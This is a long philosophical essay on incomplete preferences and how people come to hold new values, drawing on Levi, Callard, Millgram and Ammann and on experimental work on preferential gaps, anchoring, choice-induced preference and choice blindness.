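This depends on whether the manager permits the weights between the extremes. If she permitted only 0 and 1, even an all-rounder with 6 for each skill would never come first. Levi thinks anyone who permits two weights should permit every weight between them, because they then rule out less and keep an open mind. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish accept his rule of admissibility but resist this requirement.

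A manager who permits only the extremes and one who permits everything between them have the same preferential gaps, since neither can rank any two of the applicants. But under Levi's rule only the second manager may hire the improved all-rounder. So an agent's preferences and gaps don't always determine what the agent may choose. Under maximality they do, because one can check an option against its rivals one at a time. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that, under certain general conditions, maximality is the only kind of rule for which choices between pairs determine all larger choices.

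Levi's rule can also forbid a choice that it allowed before a new applicant appeared. If only the typist and the original all-rounder apply, the manager may hire either, since the all-rounder comes first at any weight below 0.4. Once the shorthand writer applies, the manager may no longer hire the all-rounder. Many economists treat this pattern as inconsistent, but Levi accepts it. It occurs here because the shorthand writer beats both other applicants at every weight where the all-rounder beats the typist.

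Another objection is that Levi's rule rejects compromises too readily. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives a case in which the rule rejects a third action that seems the rational choice. It compares the rule with a more cautious one, associated with Peter Gärdenfors, that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the cautious rule, the manager would have to hire the all-rounder, because the all-rounder scores at least 4 and each specialist could score 0. The paper acknowledges that the cautious rule may be too pessimistic.

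A defender of Levi could reply that if the manager later settles on a weight, she will think hiring the all-rounder was a mistake, whichever weight she chooses. But she may care how large her mistake could be. Depending on the weight, the all-rounder falls short of the best applicant by between 1 and 6 points, and the typist by between 0 and 10. A manager who accepts a certain but moderate loss to avoid the risk of a large one does not seem irrational.

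### Retreating to common ground

Levi models conflicts of value on disagreements about facts. Suppose one detective is sure that the butler committed a murder, and another is sure that the cook did. If each argues from his own conviction, each begs the question against the other. They can instead assume only what they both believe, at least for the sake of argument, and look for evidence while treating both the butler and the cook as suspects.

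Levi thinks people can treat values in the same way. If the manager favours typing and her business partner favours shorthand, each can treat both rankings as permissible. Levi distinguishes this shared starting point from the agreement they may reach at the end of inquiry. If they have no time to inquire, they can choose from the starting point, and they may hire either specialist.

Hiring the typist on Friday would not resolve the conflict. Levi holds that when several options are admissible, a person may choose any of them consistently with her values. The manager's choice would not rule out any ranking, and if the same applicants came back for another vacancy, she could hire the shorthand writer.

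Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, places Levi in the tradition of the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces the idea of retreating to common ground to Peirce's principle that one should not block the path of inquiry. Levi used the principle against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, whom he read as holding that rival scientific theories may have no common ground from which to judge them neutrally. He also thought that insisting, before inquiring, that two options are incommensurable blocks inquiry. This challenges Raz's view that the student's two duties are incomparable. Raz could answer that he reached this view by thinking about such cases, and that a rule about how to inquire cannot guarantee that there is a ranking to find.

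People may also share less than they seem to. Suppose two partners both want to let their staff work from home. One is 90% sure that the staff would work less, and wants a more relaxed firm. The other is 90% sure that they would work more, and wants a more productive one. If a good result counts as 1, a bad one as −1 and no change as 0, each partner expects the plan to be worth 0.8. But the first partner's prediction combined with the second partner's values gives −0.8. Levi would include this mixed view in their common ground, along with the opposite mixture, because the partners disagree separately about facts and about values. Their common ground would then no longer favour the plan, since they preferred it for incompatible reasons.

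Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish questioned Levi's defence of this way of combining views. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Levi replied to them and to Stephen Leeds, who had objected that Levi's rule of choice depends on how one divides up the possible consequences.

A person who already has a complete ranking would start Levi's kind of inquiry by making that ranking incomplete. This suggests a way around the puzzle of the fixed utility function. An agent who could not see a reversal of its values as an improvement might first suspend judgement between the old ranking and a rival, and then rule out the old one. But the first step is still a loss by the agent's present values. If the manager is sure that typing matters more, suspending judgement will permit her to hire someone she now considers worse. Levi accepts a similar loss in the case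 of belief, where people give up information when they suspend judgement and hope to gain a better theory later. The manager would also need a reason to accept the loss, and she might find one in her partner's disagreement or in a conflict with something else she values.

### Whether a weighting can be true

Levi does not think the parallel with belief is complete. A detective can suspend judgement between the butler and the cook while thinking each is 50% likely to be guilty. But if the manager thinks the true weight on typing is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and averages the two as the career-chooser might have done, she gets a complete ranking and is no longer in suspense between the two weights.

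Levi adapted this argument from one that Leonard Savage had sketched about probabilities. He concluded that judgements of probability and of value are neither true nor false, since otherwise people could not suspend judgement between them. The argument assumes that someone who is unsure which weight is true must act on the average. A person who believes there is a true weight could reject this assumption and keep both weights under consideration until she knows more. It is also strange to infer from a rule against obstructing inquiry that values cannot be true. If the rule conflicted with the facts about value, one might give up the rule.

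This affects whether the manager can learn. At the start of *Hard Choices*, Levi criticises the idea that everyone has known good from evil since Adam ate the forbidden fruit, so that people only need to train their wills to do what they know is right. He thinks moral knowledge, like scientific knowledge, is fragmentary and can be improved. But if no weighting is true, the manager cannot go wrong by accepting a false one, though she can still inquire badly. For example, she might rule out her partner's ranking because he is irritating, declare the question unanswerable without looking into it, or treat Friday's hiring as if it had settled the matter.

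### What could count against a ranking

Facts can rule out a ranking when the manager values something only as a means, as in the poisonous mushroom case. If she learns that the firm has bought dictation machines and nobody will need shorthand, she should stop permitting weights that favour shorthand.

A moral version of the case is harder. Suppose one applicant is more skilled, and the other has been out of work for a year and has children to support. The manager knows all this and still has no view on how much need should count against skill. It isn't clear what observation would show her that one weighting is wrong.

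Levi's closing chapter, *Conflict and Inquiry* (1986), takes up Dewey's account of how such inquiries begin. People's habits of valuing fit together well until something unexpected happens and they can no longer follow them all. The conflict prompts them to revise their habits to remove it. This explains why the manager would start to inquire, but she could remove the conflict equally well by no longer caring about need or by no longer caring about skill. The chapter is only four pages long, and in the preface to *Hard Choices* Levi says he has taken "some first steps" on Dewey's question of how far people can treat questions of value as scientists treat theirs.

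Levi's account of science is more developed. As Olsson explains, an inquirer tries to gain valuable information and avoid error in the next change she makes to her beliefs. Information is more valuable when, for instance, it is simpler or explains more. The two aims can conflict, as James pointed out and Levi agrees in *Hard Choices*, because a person who badly wants an answer will accept one on weaker evidence. The manager has something like the first aim, because a narrower range of weights would settle more of her choices. But if weights cannot be false, she has no obvious counterpart to the aim of avoiding error. If she had only the first aim, she would do best to throw out weights until one was left, and it would not matter which.

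Her other commitments somewhat limit the weights she can accept. She may think a hospital would be wrong to hire a worse surgeon because he needed the money, and find no difference that would justify hiring the needier candidate in her office however much less skilled he was. She then has a reason to rule out weights that let need decide everything. But another manager, reasoning just as carefully from a conviction about what employers owe to the poor, might rule out weights that the first manager keeps.

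Some of what the manager finds will be views she was already committed to. Levi distinguishes a change in a person's commitments from a change in how well she lives up to them, and Olsson gives an example about belief. A woman who knows that Nancy is south of Hamburg learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, even if she only notices this later. Similarly, the manager may notice that her existing commitments already rule out a weighting, and she has then worked out her values without adding to them. Olsson doubts that the distinction achieves all that Levi wants, because a theory of how commitments change would be empty if taking on a commitment did not make a person more likely to carry it out. For example, the manager might conclude that need should count for more and still hire as before.

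### Where inquiry may stop

Levi argued that people can often reduce a conflict of values but cannot always eliminate it, so inquiry may leave more than one ranking. Suppose the manager with the three original applicants finds good reason to rule out every weight on typing below 0.45. The typist is now worth at least 4.5, so she prefers the typist to the all-rounder, who is worth 4. But the shorthand writer still beats the typist by 5.5 to 4.5 at a weight of 0.45, and loses to the typist at any weight above 0.5. Her preferences are only partially completed, and she may still hire either specialist.

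Peirce's principle gives her a reason not to rule out further progress. In one of his examples, which Olsson recounts, the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, but scientists soon began to find out with the spectroscope. The stars, however, already had a chemical composition to discover. If Levi is right that no weighting is true, she might have nothing comparable to find, even with a better method of inquiry.

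Later writers have made more use of Levi's description of value conflict than of his hope that inquiry could settle it. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) cite him in arguing that models of everyday choice wrongly assume people can measure all their values on one scale. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, credit him with drawing early attention to indeterminate values. They add that values may be vague, as "trust" and "efficiency" are in debates about nuclear power, so a person may be unsure what a value means as well as how much weight to give it.

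Hermerén and colleagues say a person has value uncertainty when she cannot decide at a given time how her values rank or how far apart they are. She has value instability when her view of this changes over time. Their examples of instability include people who adopt the values of co-workers whose acceptance they want. But the definition does not depend on why the view changed, so it also covers a manager who narrowed her weights through careful inquiry. They see instability mainly as a nuisance, especially for people who make policies that have to last. The cause of a change may not matter much for that purpose, but it determines whether the change is learning or drift.

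According to Olsson, Levi thought that people must justify changes in their beliefs but need not justify their current beliefs to themselves. Levi wrote that epistemologists should care about "the improvement of knowledge rather than its pedigree". Suppose the same holds for values, and the manager spends a year having lunch with colleagues who despise shorthand. Without thinking about it, she comes to give typing a weight of 0.8. She had no good reason for the change, but she needs no justification for keeping the new weight unless something makes her doubt it. Olsson disagrees with Levi about pedigree, and argues that it is reasonable to care how people came by their beliefs once we consider the social side of knowledge. The manager's partner, who still permits the lower weights, would then have good reason to ask how she came by the new one.

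## Three people who come to love jazz: the same new value reached by different routes

The manager who came away from lunch giving typing a new weight could have reached the same weight by careful inquiry. To see what difference the route makes, we can hold the new value fixed and vary only how someone came to have it. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argued that people's values really change during their lives, then compared three people who all come to love jazz.

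Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves jazz, and sleeps through parts of it. But he suspects that the music has a value he can't yet grasp, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he appreciates jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz at first. Then a recommender system, the software that picks videos for a viewer, keeps offering videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

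Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic, Elsa's objectionable and Finley's somewhere in between. All three now value the same thing, so what they value can't explain these different judgments.

Their preferences can't explain it either. Suppose, with made-up scores, that each of them gives an evening at the theatre 6 and at first accepts any score from 2 to 9 for an evening of jazz, so they have a preferential gap between the two. Later they accept only scores from 8 to 9 for jazz, so they prefer jazz. Each has filled the gap in the same way and kept every earlier preference. If they had at first accepted only scores from 2 to 4 for jazz, they would have preferred the theatre, and would have had to give up that preference to come to prefer jazz.

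Finley, who started with no attitude to jazz, fits this description best. Daniel was bored, so he might well have preferred a play on the night of the concert. But he could have preferred a play that evening without having any view about whether jazz deserved a place in his life.

### Whether Daniel can judge the change beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people so much that nobody can rationally choose them in the usual way. Her main example is having a first child. People normally choose by imagining what each outcome would be like, but Paul thinks nobody can do this for parenthood without having been a parent. Parenthood may also change what people care about most, and it is unclear whether they should decide by their present preferences or their future ones.

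Edna Ullmann-Margalit had made a similar argument about marriage and emigration. Callard (2017) explains in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that Ullmann-Margalit thought any verdict on such a choice arbitrarily favours either the person's old reasons or her new ones. Ullmann-Margalit did not call these choices irrational, because a choice can only be irrational if there was a rational way to make it.

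Learning to love jazz is a much smaller change, but Daniel faces a version of both problems. If he had preferred the theatre, his old and new preferences would conflict, and he would have to decide which should count. If he began with a gap, his old preferences don't conflict with the new one, so this problem largely disappears. He still can't tell whether jazz will be worth 2 or 9 to him. Under maximality, he may either take it up or stay at home.

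A gap in his preferences also helps explain why the time and money involved need not put him off. Callard describes a man called Bill who takes a music appreciation class and buys a symphony subscription, although he could have spent both on things he already cares about. If Bill had been exactly indifferent, the price of a ticket should have put him off, but with a gap he could pay it without acting against any preference.

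Some of Paul's critics think people can predict more than she allows. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a person can learn from others how good an experience is without learning what it is like, as Daniel might from his friend. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. But a correct prediction would not show that a change was learning, since Elsa could have predicted that the cult would leave her happily listening to jazz.

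Paul's solution is that people can choose such an experience to discover what new preferences they would have. Callard objects that this would give someone the same reason to have a child as to emigrate. It would also give Elsa a reason to join the cult. An example in Chang's *Introduction* suggests a further problem. Someone choosing between a Hitchcock film and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses doesn't know how much she would enjoy the Bach, so she decides by novelty instead. Chang says that she now faces a different choice. In the same way, Daniel may find that he wants to discover something new and still not know whether jazz is worth more to him than the theatre.

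### Aspiring to a value one cannot yet see

Agnes Callard thinks people can acquire new values rationally, but gradually rather than in a single decision. She calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. When Callard was a vegetarian, she visited relatives in Hungary and decided that a good guest should eat the meat they had cooked, and enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she knew what she would gain. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she could only have said that she wanted "a fulfilling life". She began to see what was valuable about classics as she translated thousands of pages of Greek and Latin.

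An aspirant acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason. She can already appreciate part of this reason, but she will fully understand the rest only once she becomes the person she is trying to be. Daniel might go to a second concert because he trusts his friend's taste and because of something in the music that he can't yet hear. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that these reasons are a problem for internalism, the view that a person's reasons are those she could reach by reasoning well from her present desires.

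In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) tries to answer a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from values he already had, he has only worked out their consequences. If it doesn't, it came to him by accident or from outside, and he did not change himself. Suppose he hates jazz and learns that he will lose his friend unless he comes to like it. If he cares about the friend more than he hates jazz, his old values settle whether to learn to like jazz or give up the friend. If they don't settle it, his choice seems arbitrary.

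Callard answers that the aspirant's standard comes from the self she is trying to become. Whether Daniel listens well depends on what a person who appreciates jazz would hear. His present hopes and habits cause him to go to concerts, and his later self only sets the standard for those efforts, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

Some people fill a gap without being aspirants in this sense. Callard describes Sartre's student as not already more committed to his mother or to his country. If he cared deeply about both, she says, choosing his mother only develops concerns he already had. Daniel's gap is different because he doesn't yet appreciate one of the two things he is comparing. He also has less to give up than someone with an opposed value. Callard mentions adults who call themselves "child-free by choice" and prize the freedom this gives them. To become glad parents, they would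 have to give up something they know to be good in exchange for something that may not be.

Elsa is a harder case for Callard's account, because her later self also loves jazz, and by that self's standard the cult succeeded. Callard could reply that Elsa did not guide herself to her love of jazz. Following Raz, Callard holds that a change is a person's own work if the person makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. But the cult has an ideology, and Elsa may sincerely take its claims about jazz to be reasons.

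Callard also says in her 2017 essay that she is assuming the changes she discusses are for the better. If jazz is worth loving, Daniel could have missed what was good about it, so he may have learned something. But his later approval can't show that jazz is worth loving, because people who have been misled also approve of what they now value.

A sceptic might say that Daniel must have appreciated jazz slightly from the start, and that this explains everything he did. Callard admits that most examples of aspiration can be reinterpreted this way, so she relies on the example of college students. She thinks that someone who studies art history to find out what is good about it is neither like a small child, whose teachers are wholly responsible for how the child changes, nor like a customer, who knows before arriving what to buy. This describes many students convincingly, but it doesn't clearly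 show that they need a special kind of reason, because they might just be curious and trust teachers who have been right before.

### Learning what matters from experience

Elijah Millgram thinks people often learn what to value in much the same way they learn other things. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says adults find out what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised, and then generalise. He went into philosophy expecting to solve problems that would stay solved. He came to think this never happens, but found that he learned a great deal from trying to solve problems and from taking apart other people's solutions.

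Millgram calls this kind of reasoning practical induction. Buckareff, in a review of Millgram's book *Practical Induction* (1997), gives the example of a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that it is worth drinking. Daniel could similarly conclude that jazz is worth his time because he liked a record and was moved by a concert.

One could object that the drinker already wanted a pleasant drink and only learned from experience to predict that Guinness would be one. Millgram accepts that some cases are like this, but argues that they can't all be, because people who take up an unfamiliar activity may have no existing desire that matches what they discover about it. Buckareff is not certain that this answers the objection, since a very general desire, such as a desire for pleasure, might match almost anything. Ammann considers a similar explanation of a man who comes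 to love poetry, and replies that it could explain any change of values but wouldn't help us predict whether he will like jazz next. That is a good reason to distrust the explanation, though it doesn't prove that he has no such underlying desire.

Chang thinks that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. In an essay for the collection that her *Introduction* opens, Millgram argued that comparability is a result of practical reasoning, and that people can begin to reason without it. As Buckareff explains, Millgram thinks people must "square" their conflicting concerns to act as unified agents, and that they do this with judgements reached by practical induction. Daniel may have no idea after one concert how jazz compares with the theatre, but after thirty concerts and thirty plays he may know that a good concert is worth missing an average play for.

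If this is right, we should expect people to have gaps whenever they start something unfamiliar, which they can fill with more experience. They can also find out that they were wrong. Levi's office manager had no obvious way to find evidence against a weighting, but Daniel could go to ten more concerts and be bored by all of them. Someone who began by preferring the theatre could learn in the same way, but she would be less likely to go to the concerts.

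Elsa's experience is much worse evidence. She may be pleasantly surprised by every record, but if the cult drugs her before playing them, she would enjoy them whether or not the music was good. Finley's enjoyment is harder to assess. The videos may have helped Finley notice things in the music that are worth hearing, or Finley may have got into the habit of watching and come to like whatever was on. It would help to know whether Finley still enjoys jazz after a month without the videos.

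Millgram thinks people also have to find out what morality requires. Pleasure and disappointment seem less reliable guides here, since a man who is pleasantly surprised by how little his cruelty bothers him has not learned that cruelty is acceptable. He would need to notice what it does to other people and see this as a reason to stop.

### Clara's honesty: refining a value or unfolding it

People can also fill a gap by making a vague value more exact, as Petersen suggested. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) introduces this idea with Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stopping or changing. Many people would like such a system, but nobody could order parts until someone had decided exactly what to build. "Being a good friend" is a similarly vague goal.

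Henry Richardson developed the best-known account of how people can reason about such ends. His book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) describes a difficulty in reasoning about conflicts between values. If all values had a common measure, people would only have to work out which option scored highest. They would have little need to refine their idea of each value, and they could not easily question the measure itself. But if there is no common measure, it may seem that they can't reason about the conflict at all.

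Richardson's solution is for people to specify their ends, which means making a vague end more precise by adding, for example, when it applies and to whom. They choose the version that fits best with everything else they accept. They don't need what he calls "strong commensurability", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a true general ranking of one value against another. A person may not know how honesty compares with kindness in general, but still work out what honesty requires when a sick friend asks how he looks.

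Ammann gives an example of this kind. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think it also ruled out deceiving people without saying anything false. Suppose a colleague asks whether she has finished a report. She could admit that she has barely begun, or say truthfully that she was working on it last night and let him assume it is nearly done. Her old idea of honesty permits both answers, and suppose her other values don't rank them either. Under her new idea, she prefers the admission. This fills a gap in her preferences, and anyone who meets her new standard also meets her old one.

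Ammann proposes that a change in values is genuine only if it could, "in the relevant sense", have gone another way. If the change was inevitable, it was merely the unfolding of a value the person already had. Ammann thinks Clara's change was genuine, and not just what Clara had always meant by honesty, because Clara could reasonably have refined honesty in other ways. She might have decided that some white lies were acceptable, or that it mattered whether people were honest gladly or only from duty.

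Ammann makes the same point about a child who is horrified by violence. The child might become a pacifist, or might come to think that a strong state is needed to keep violence down. An observer may be unable to predict which will happen only because she can't see a value the child already has. But if the outcome really depends on what the child later experiences, the early horror did not contain either view.

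Ammann's test distinguishes new values from old ones, but not learning from drift. A change that could have gone several equally reasonable ways is genuine by this test, and is hard to call learning because it could have gone those other ways. But if misleading people is wrong for the same reasons as lying to them, Clara might have been bound to reach her new view as long as she thought carefully. By this test her change could look like mere unfolding, though it would be a good example of moral learning.

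The answer depends on what made the change inevitable. If Clara's earlier values already implied that misleading people was dishonest, she has only noticed what she was committed to, like the woman in Olsson's example who learns from a map where Helsinki is. But suppose her earlier values left this open, and her colleague then told her that he had promised the report to a client because of what she said. She might see that she had wronged him just as a lie would have. Her old values did not imply this conclusion, but she had a reason for it, and dismissing it would have been a mistake.

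Clara could also explain the change to others. *The Politics of Incommensurability* (Bourke, 2011) treats the ability to give an account of a choice as a mark of practical reasoning, and argues that people can do this even when the values at stake have no common measure. But someone who had come to accept white lies could probably give an account too, perhaps by describing a dying relative whom the truth would only have hurt. Clara's explanation helps others check her reasons, but they may still find those reasons no better than the other person's.

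### Ammann's test: choosing the change and being able to stop it

Ammann asks whether a change in values was legitimate, rather than whether the new value is better than the old one. She thinks the question of which is better may be confused, since a change in values also changes the standard by which a person would judge it. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came to hold power and how it uses that power. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determined it herself, and the more she could slow, stop or redirect it.

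Daniel does well by this test, because he chose to listen to jazz and could have stopped at any time. Elsa does badly even if she freely went to her first few meetings, because the cult then used methods designed to overcome her resistance. Finley is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but Finley did not set out to explore jazz, and the company behind the recommender system had commercial reasons to keep people watching, perhaps compulsively.

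Being able to stop watching may protect people less when they start with a gap in their preferences. Someone who disliked jazz would notice that the videos were changing her and would have a reason to turn them off. The videos went against none of Finley's preferences, so Finley was free to take each step and had no reason to refuse.

Ammann is more broadly concerned with how AI systems affect people's values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of her 2023 talk, she argues that these systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A recommender system that showed Finley only what Finley already liked would have avoided causing an illegitimate change, but it might have prevented a legitimate one.

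One commenter on Ammann's post thought Elsa a poor example, because cults keep very few of their members and because everyone absorbs values from the people around them without much harm. The commenter then tried out a different test: a change is illegitimate if something from outside rearranges a person's brain, as when an iron rod goes through someone's skull. But antidepressants also act on the brain, and they may change what a depressed person values for the better. It might matter that patients take them voluntarily, though a patient could also agree to take a drug without knowing it would make him psychotic.

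The reader's last example is more troubling for Ammann. A person is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes her 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking it will make her more willing to take the next one. She chooses each pill herself and could stop after any of them, so she seems to pass the test until she no longer wants to stop. Ammann had already said in the post that self-determination is only part of what makes a change legitimate. The reader suggested that common sense could rule out the worst values, but a reply pointed out that common sense has changed a great deal over the centuries.

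Another reader argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop it halfway, just as someone might sensibly cross a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop. On this view, the test is whether the person would approve of the change both now and after learning more and thinking further. Ammann agreed that people are sometimes better off binding themselves to go through with something. But she doubted that there is always a single answer to what a better-informed version of a person would want, and asked how anyone could apply the test without knowing that answer.

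She also accepted that her own test would normally forbid pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war, even though the result might be good. She still preferred to keep the test because she thought giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

The test is therefore better suited to deciding what people may do to each other's values than who has learned something. Ammann says she wants to examine parenting and education next, and these are difficult cases for her. A small child who learns not to hit his sister did not choose to be taught, and his parents would not have let him opt out. But if he now holds back because he sees that hitting hurts her, he has learned something about how to treat people, even though he had very little self-determination in the process.

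## Experiments on people and language models made to choose between unranked options

Because Ammann invented Daniel, Elsa and Finley, she could say how each came to love jazz. Real people often can't tell where a preference came from. An experimenter can sometimes find out by controlling what happens to people while they go from having no settled preference to having one.

Economists have tested whether people have preferential gaps, usually with bets or consumer goods. Psychologists studying what changes people's preferences have usually not checked whether those people began with a gap. More recently, researchers have given language models very large numbers of choices and fitted rankings to the answers.

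### Whether people have gaps

When people must choose one of two options, their choice doesn't show whether they prefer it, are indifferent or have a gap in their preferences, so economists give them another way to respond. In *Are Preferences Complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small fee to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sure sum of money. Someone who is indifferent can take either one at once and save the fee. Enough people paid for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. But a person without a gap might also pay because she expects her tastes to change.

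Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used something close to a small-improvement test. People chose between a bet with unknown odds and a series of bets with known and steadily improving odds, with the option of using a coin flip to choose. Someone who is merely indifferent should use the coin only once, since the next improvement would make her prefer the known odds. About half the participants made choices that complete preferences could not explain, assuming Certainty Independence, which is roughly the principle that mixing each of two options with the same sure prize should not change which one a person prefers.

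In an earlier working paper, Cettolin and Riedl attributed the pattern to incomplete preferences. They were more cautious in the published version, because a person with complete preferences might use the coin repeatedly to hedge against the unknown odds. They ran a second experiment to separate these explanations. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, worked out which choices broad classes of complete preferences would allow, and looked for choices outside that range. They often found them among people who did not fit expected utility theory. They concluded that some people randomise on purpose because they are indifferent, some because they are hedging and some because they can't rank the options.

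People seldom report that they cannot rank two options, even when they are allowed to. In the betting experiments in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti found that about 40% of participants did so at least once, but not often. Participants contradicted themselves and reversed their preferences more often when they had to choose. Counting indirect signs like these, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated that up to 98% of participants had gaps in their rankings. This estimate is less secure than the 40%, because people with complete rankings also contradict themselves when they make mistakes.

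Another method is to let people choose more than one option from a menu. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 282 people chose bundles of gift cards this way. The choices of nearly 60% fitted one of three models of stable preferences well, including models that allow gaps in the ranking. So some of the evidence for gaps comes from people who choose consistently.

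*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose from every menu with people who could defer. For most of those who sometimes deferred, a model of transitive but incomplete preferences fitted their choices better than one of complete preferences. The people who had to choose were less consistent at first, but there was some evidence that they caught up during the experiment, without being given any new information. The paper calls this "introspective preference learning", and some of them may have been discovering tastes they already had. Others may have settled on a rule for getting through the menus, such as always taking the cheapest item, which would have made them just as consistent.

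These experiments all used money or goods, and they make it likely that many people have incomplete preferences about such things. But a person who can't rank two bets might still be sure how to rank two moral duties, or the other way round.

### Arbitrary prices and orderly valuations

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number could shape an orderly set of preferences. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard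 than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

In a second experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for one group and 50 cents for another. They then named the payment they would want for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

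These people seem to have had only a rough idea of what the noise or the keyboard was worth to them. The first number helped to settle that value, and they then judged everything else in proportion to it. Someone who saw only their later answers would find an orderly ranking and no sign that it depended on a social security number. So an orderly ranking is not evidence that the person reached it by responding to reasons.

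Later researchers have disputed how large the effect is. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reported a repeat of the noise experiment in which the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods. Irrelevant numbers may therefore matter mostly when people have little else to base a judgment on. Such numbers could still fill gaps in people's preferences, but these results give no reason to think that most preferences begin this way.

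### Whether people come to like what they chose

Elson reported that he often picks an option because he has to, without coming to want it more. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether this is typical. In the usual design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. For decades psychologists took this to show that choosing changes what people like.

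In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman values one print at 7 and another at 5, but rates them in a hurry and gives both 6. She chooses the first print because she likes it more, then rates both again with more care and gives them 7 and 5. The ratings have moved apart by two points, but her choice only reflected what she already preferred. Chen and Risen proved that this will happen on average whenever ratings are imperfect and choices carry some information about preferences. They also had people rate the items twice before choosing, and the ratings still moved apart in the same direction.

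The woman with the prints already had a complete preference, which the first rating missed and her choice helped reveal. To show that choosing can create a preference, an experimenter has to rule out this explanation.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) did so in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would appear on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one. In fact no names appeared, so the choice could not reveal any preference. People rated a destination higher after learning that they had supposedly chosen it, but not when a computer had made the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that controlled for Chen and Risen's problem, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

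Choosing an option seems to make people like it somewhat more. This can fill a gap in a person's preferences, since maximality lets her pick either option and she may then come to prefer the one she picked. But in the blind choices, nothing about the destinations could have guided the pick, so the people choosing had learned nothing about where to go on holiday. Chang might say that some of them committed themselves to a destination once they believed they had chosen it. The experiments don't rule this out, but the ratings could have changed without any such commitment.

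### Moral views that people defend after the fact

Clara could explain why she had come to think that misleading people was dishonest. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) cast doubt on how much such explanations tell us. They asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, some about general principles and some about current issues. One was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The survey sheet was on a trick clipboard, which replaced two of the statements with their opposites and left the ratings as they were. The experimenters then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

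69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and 53% at least once argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. Some may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. But Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick with political attitudes and found that people's views were still shifted a week later, more so if they had been asked to argue for the false answer.

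These people had stated a view beforehand, so it is not clear that they had gaps. People with gaps would probably be easier to fool, because the reversed statement would not contradict anything they believed. The result matters for Clara because people can give fluent reasons for a moral view even when those reasons did not lead them to it. To find out whether her reasons led her to her view, one would need to know what she noticed before she changed her mind.

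Deliberative polls are evidence on the other side. In these events, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. The organisers survey them before and after. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) asked whether deliberation changed how close a group's rankings were to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line, such as from less to more public spending, so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite on either side.

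After deliberating, more people had rankings that fitted a single line. The increase was larger on issues that had received little public attention beforehand, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement does not explain the increase.

We would expect that pattern if people were learning something. We would have no reason to expect an arbitrary starting number to affect the careful participants most. But people who read the same briefing may also adopt its way of arranging the options, and the attentive ones would do so most thoroughly. Even if they learned what the issue was about, they did not come to agree, so their values may have remained as far apart as before.

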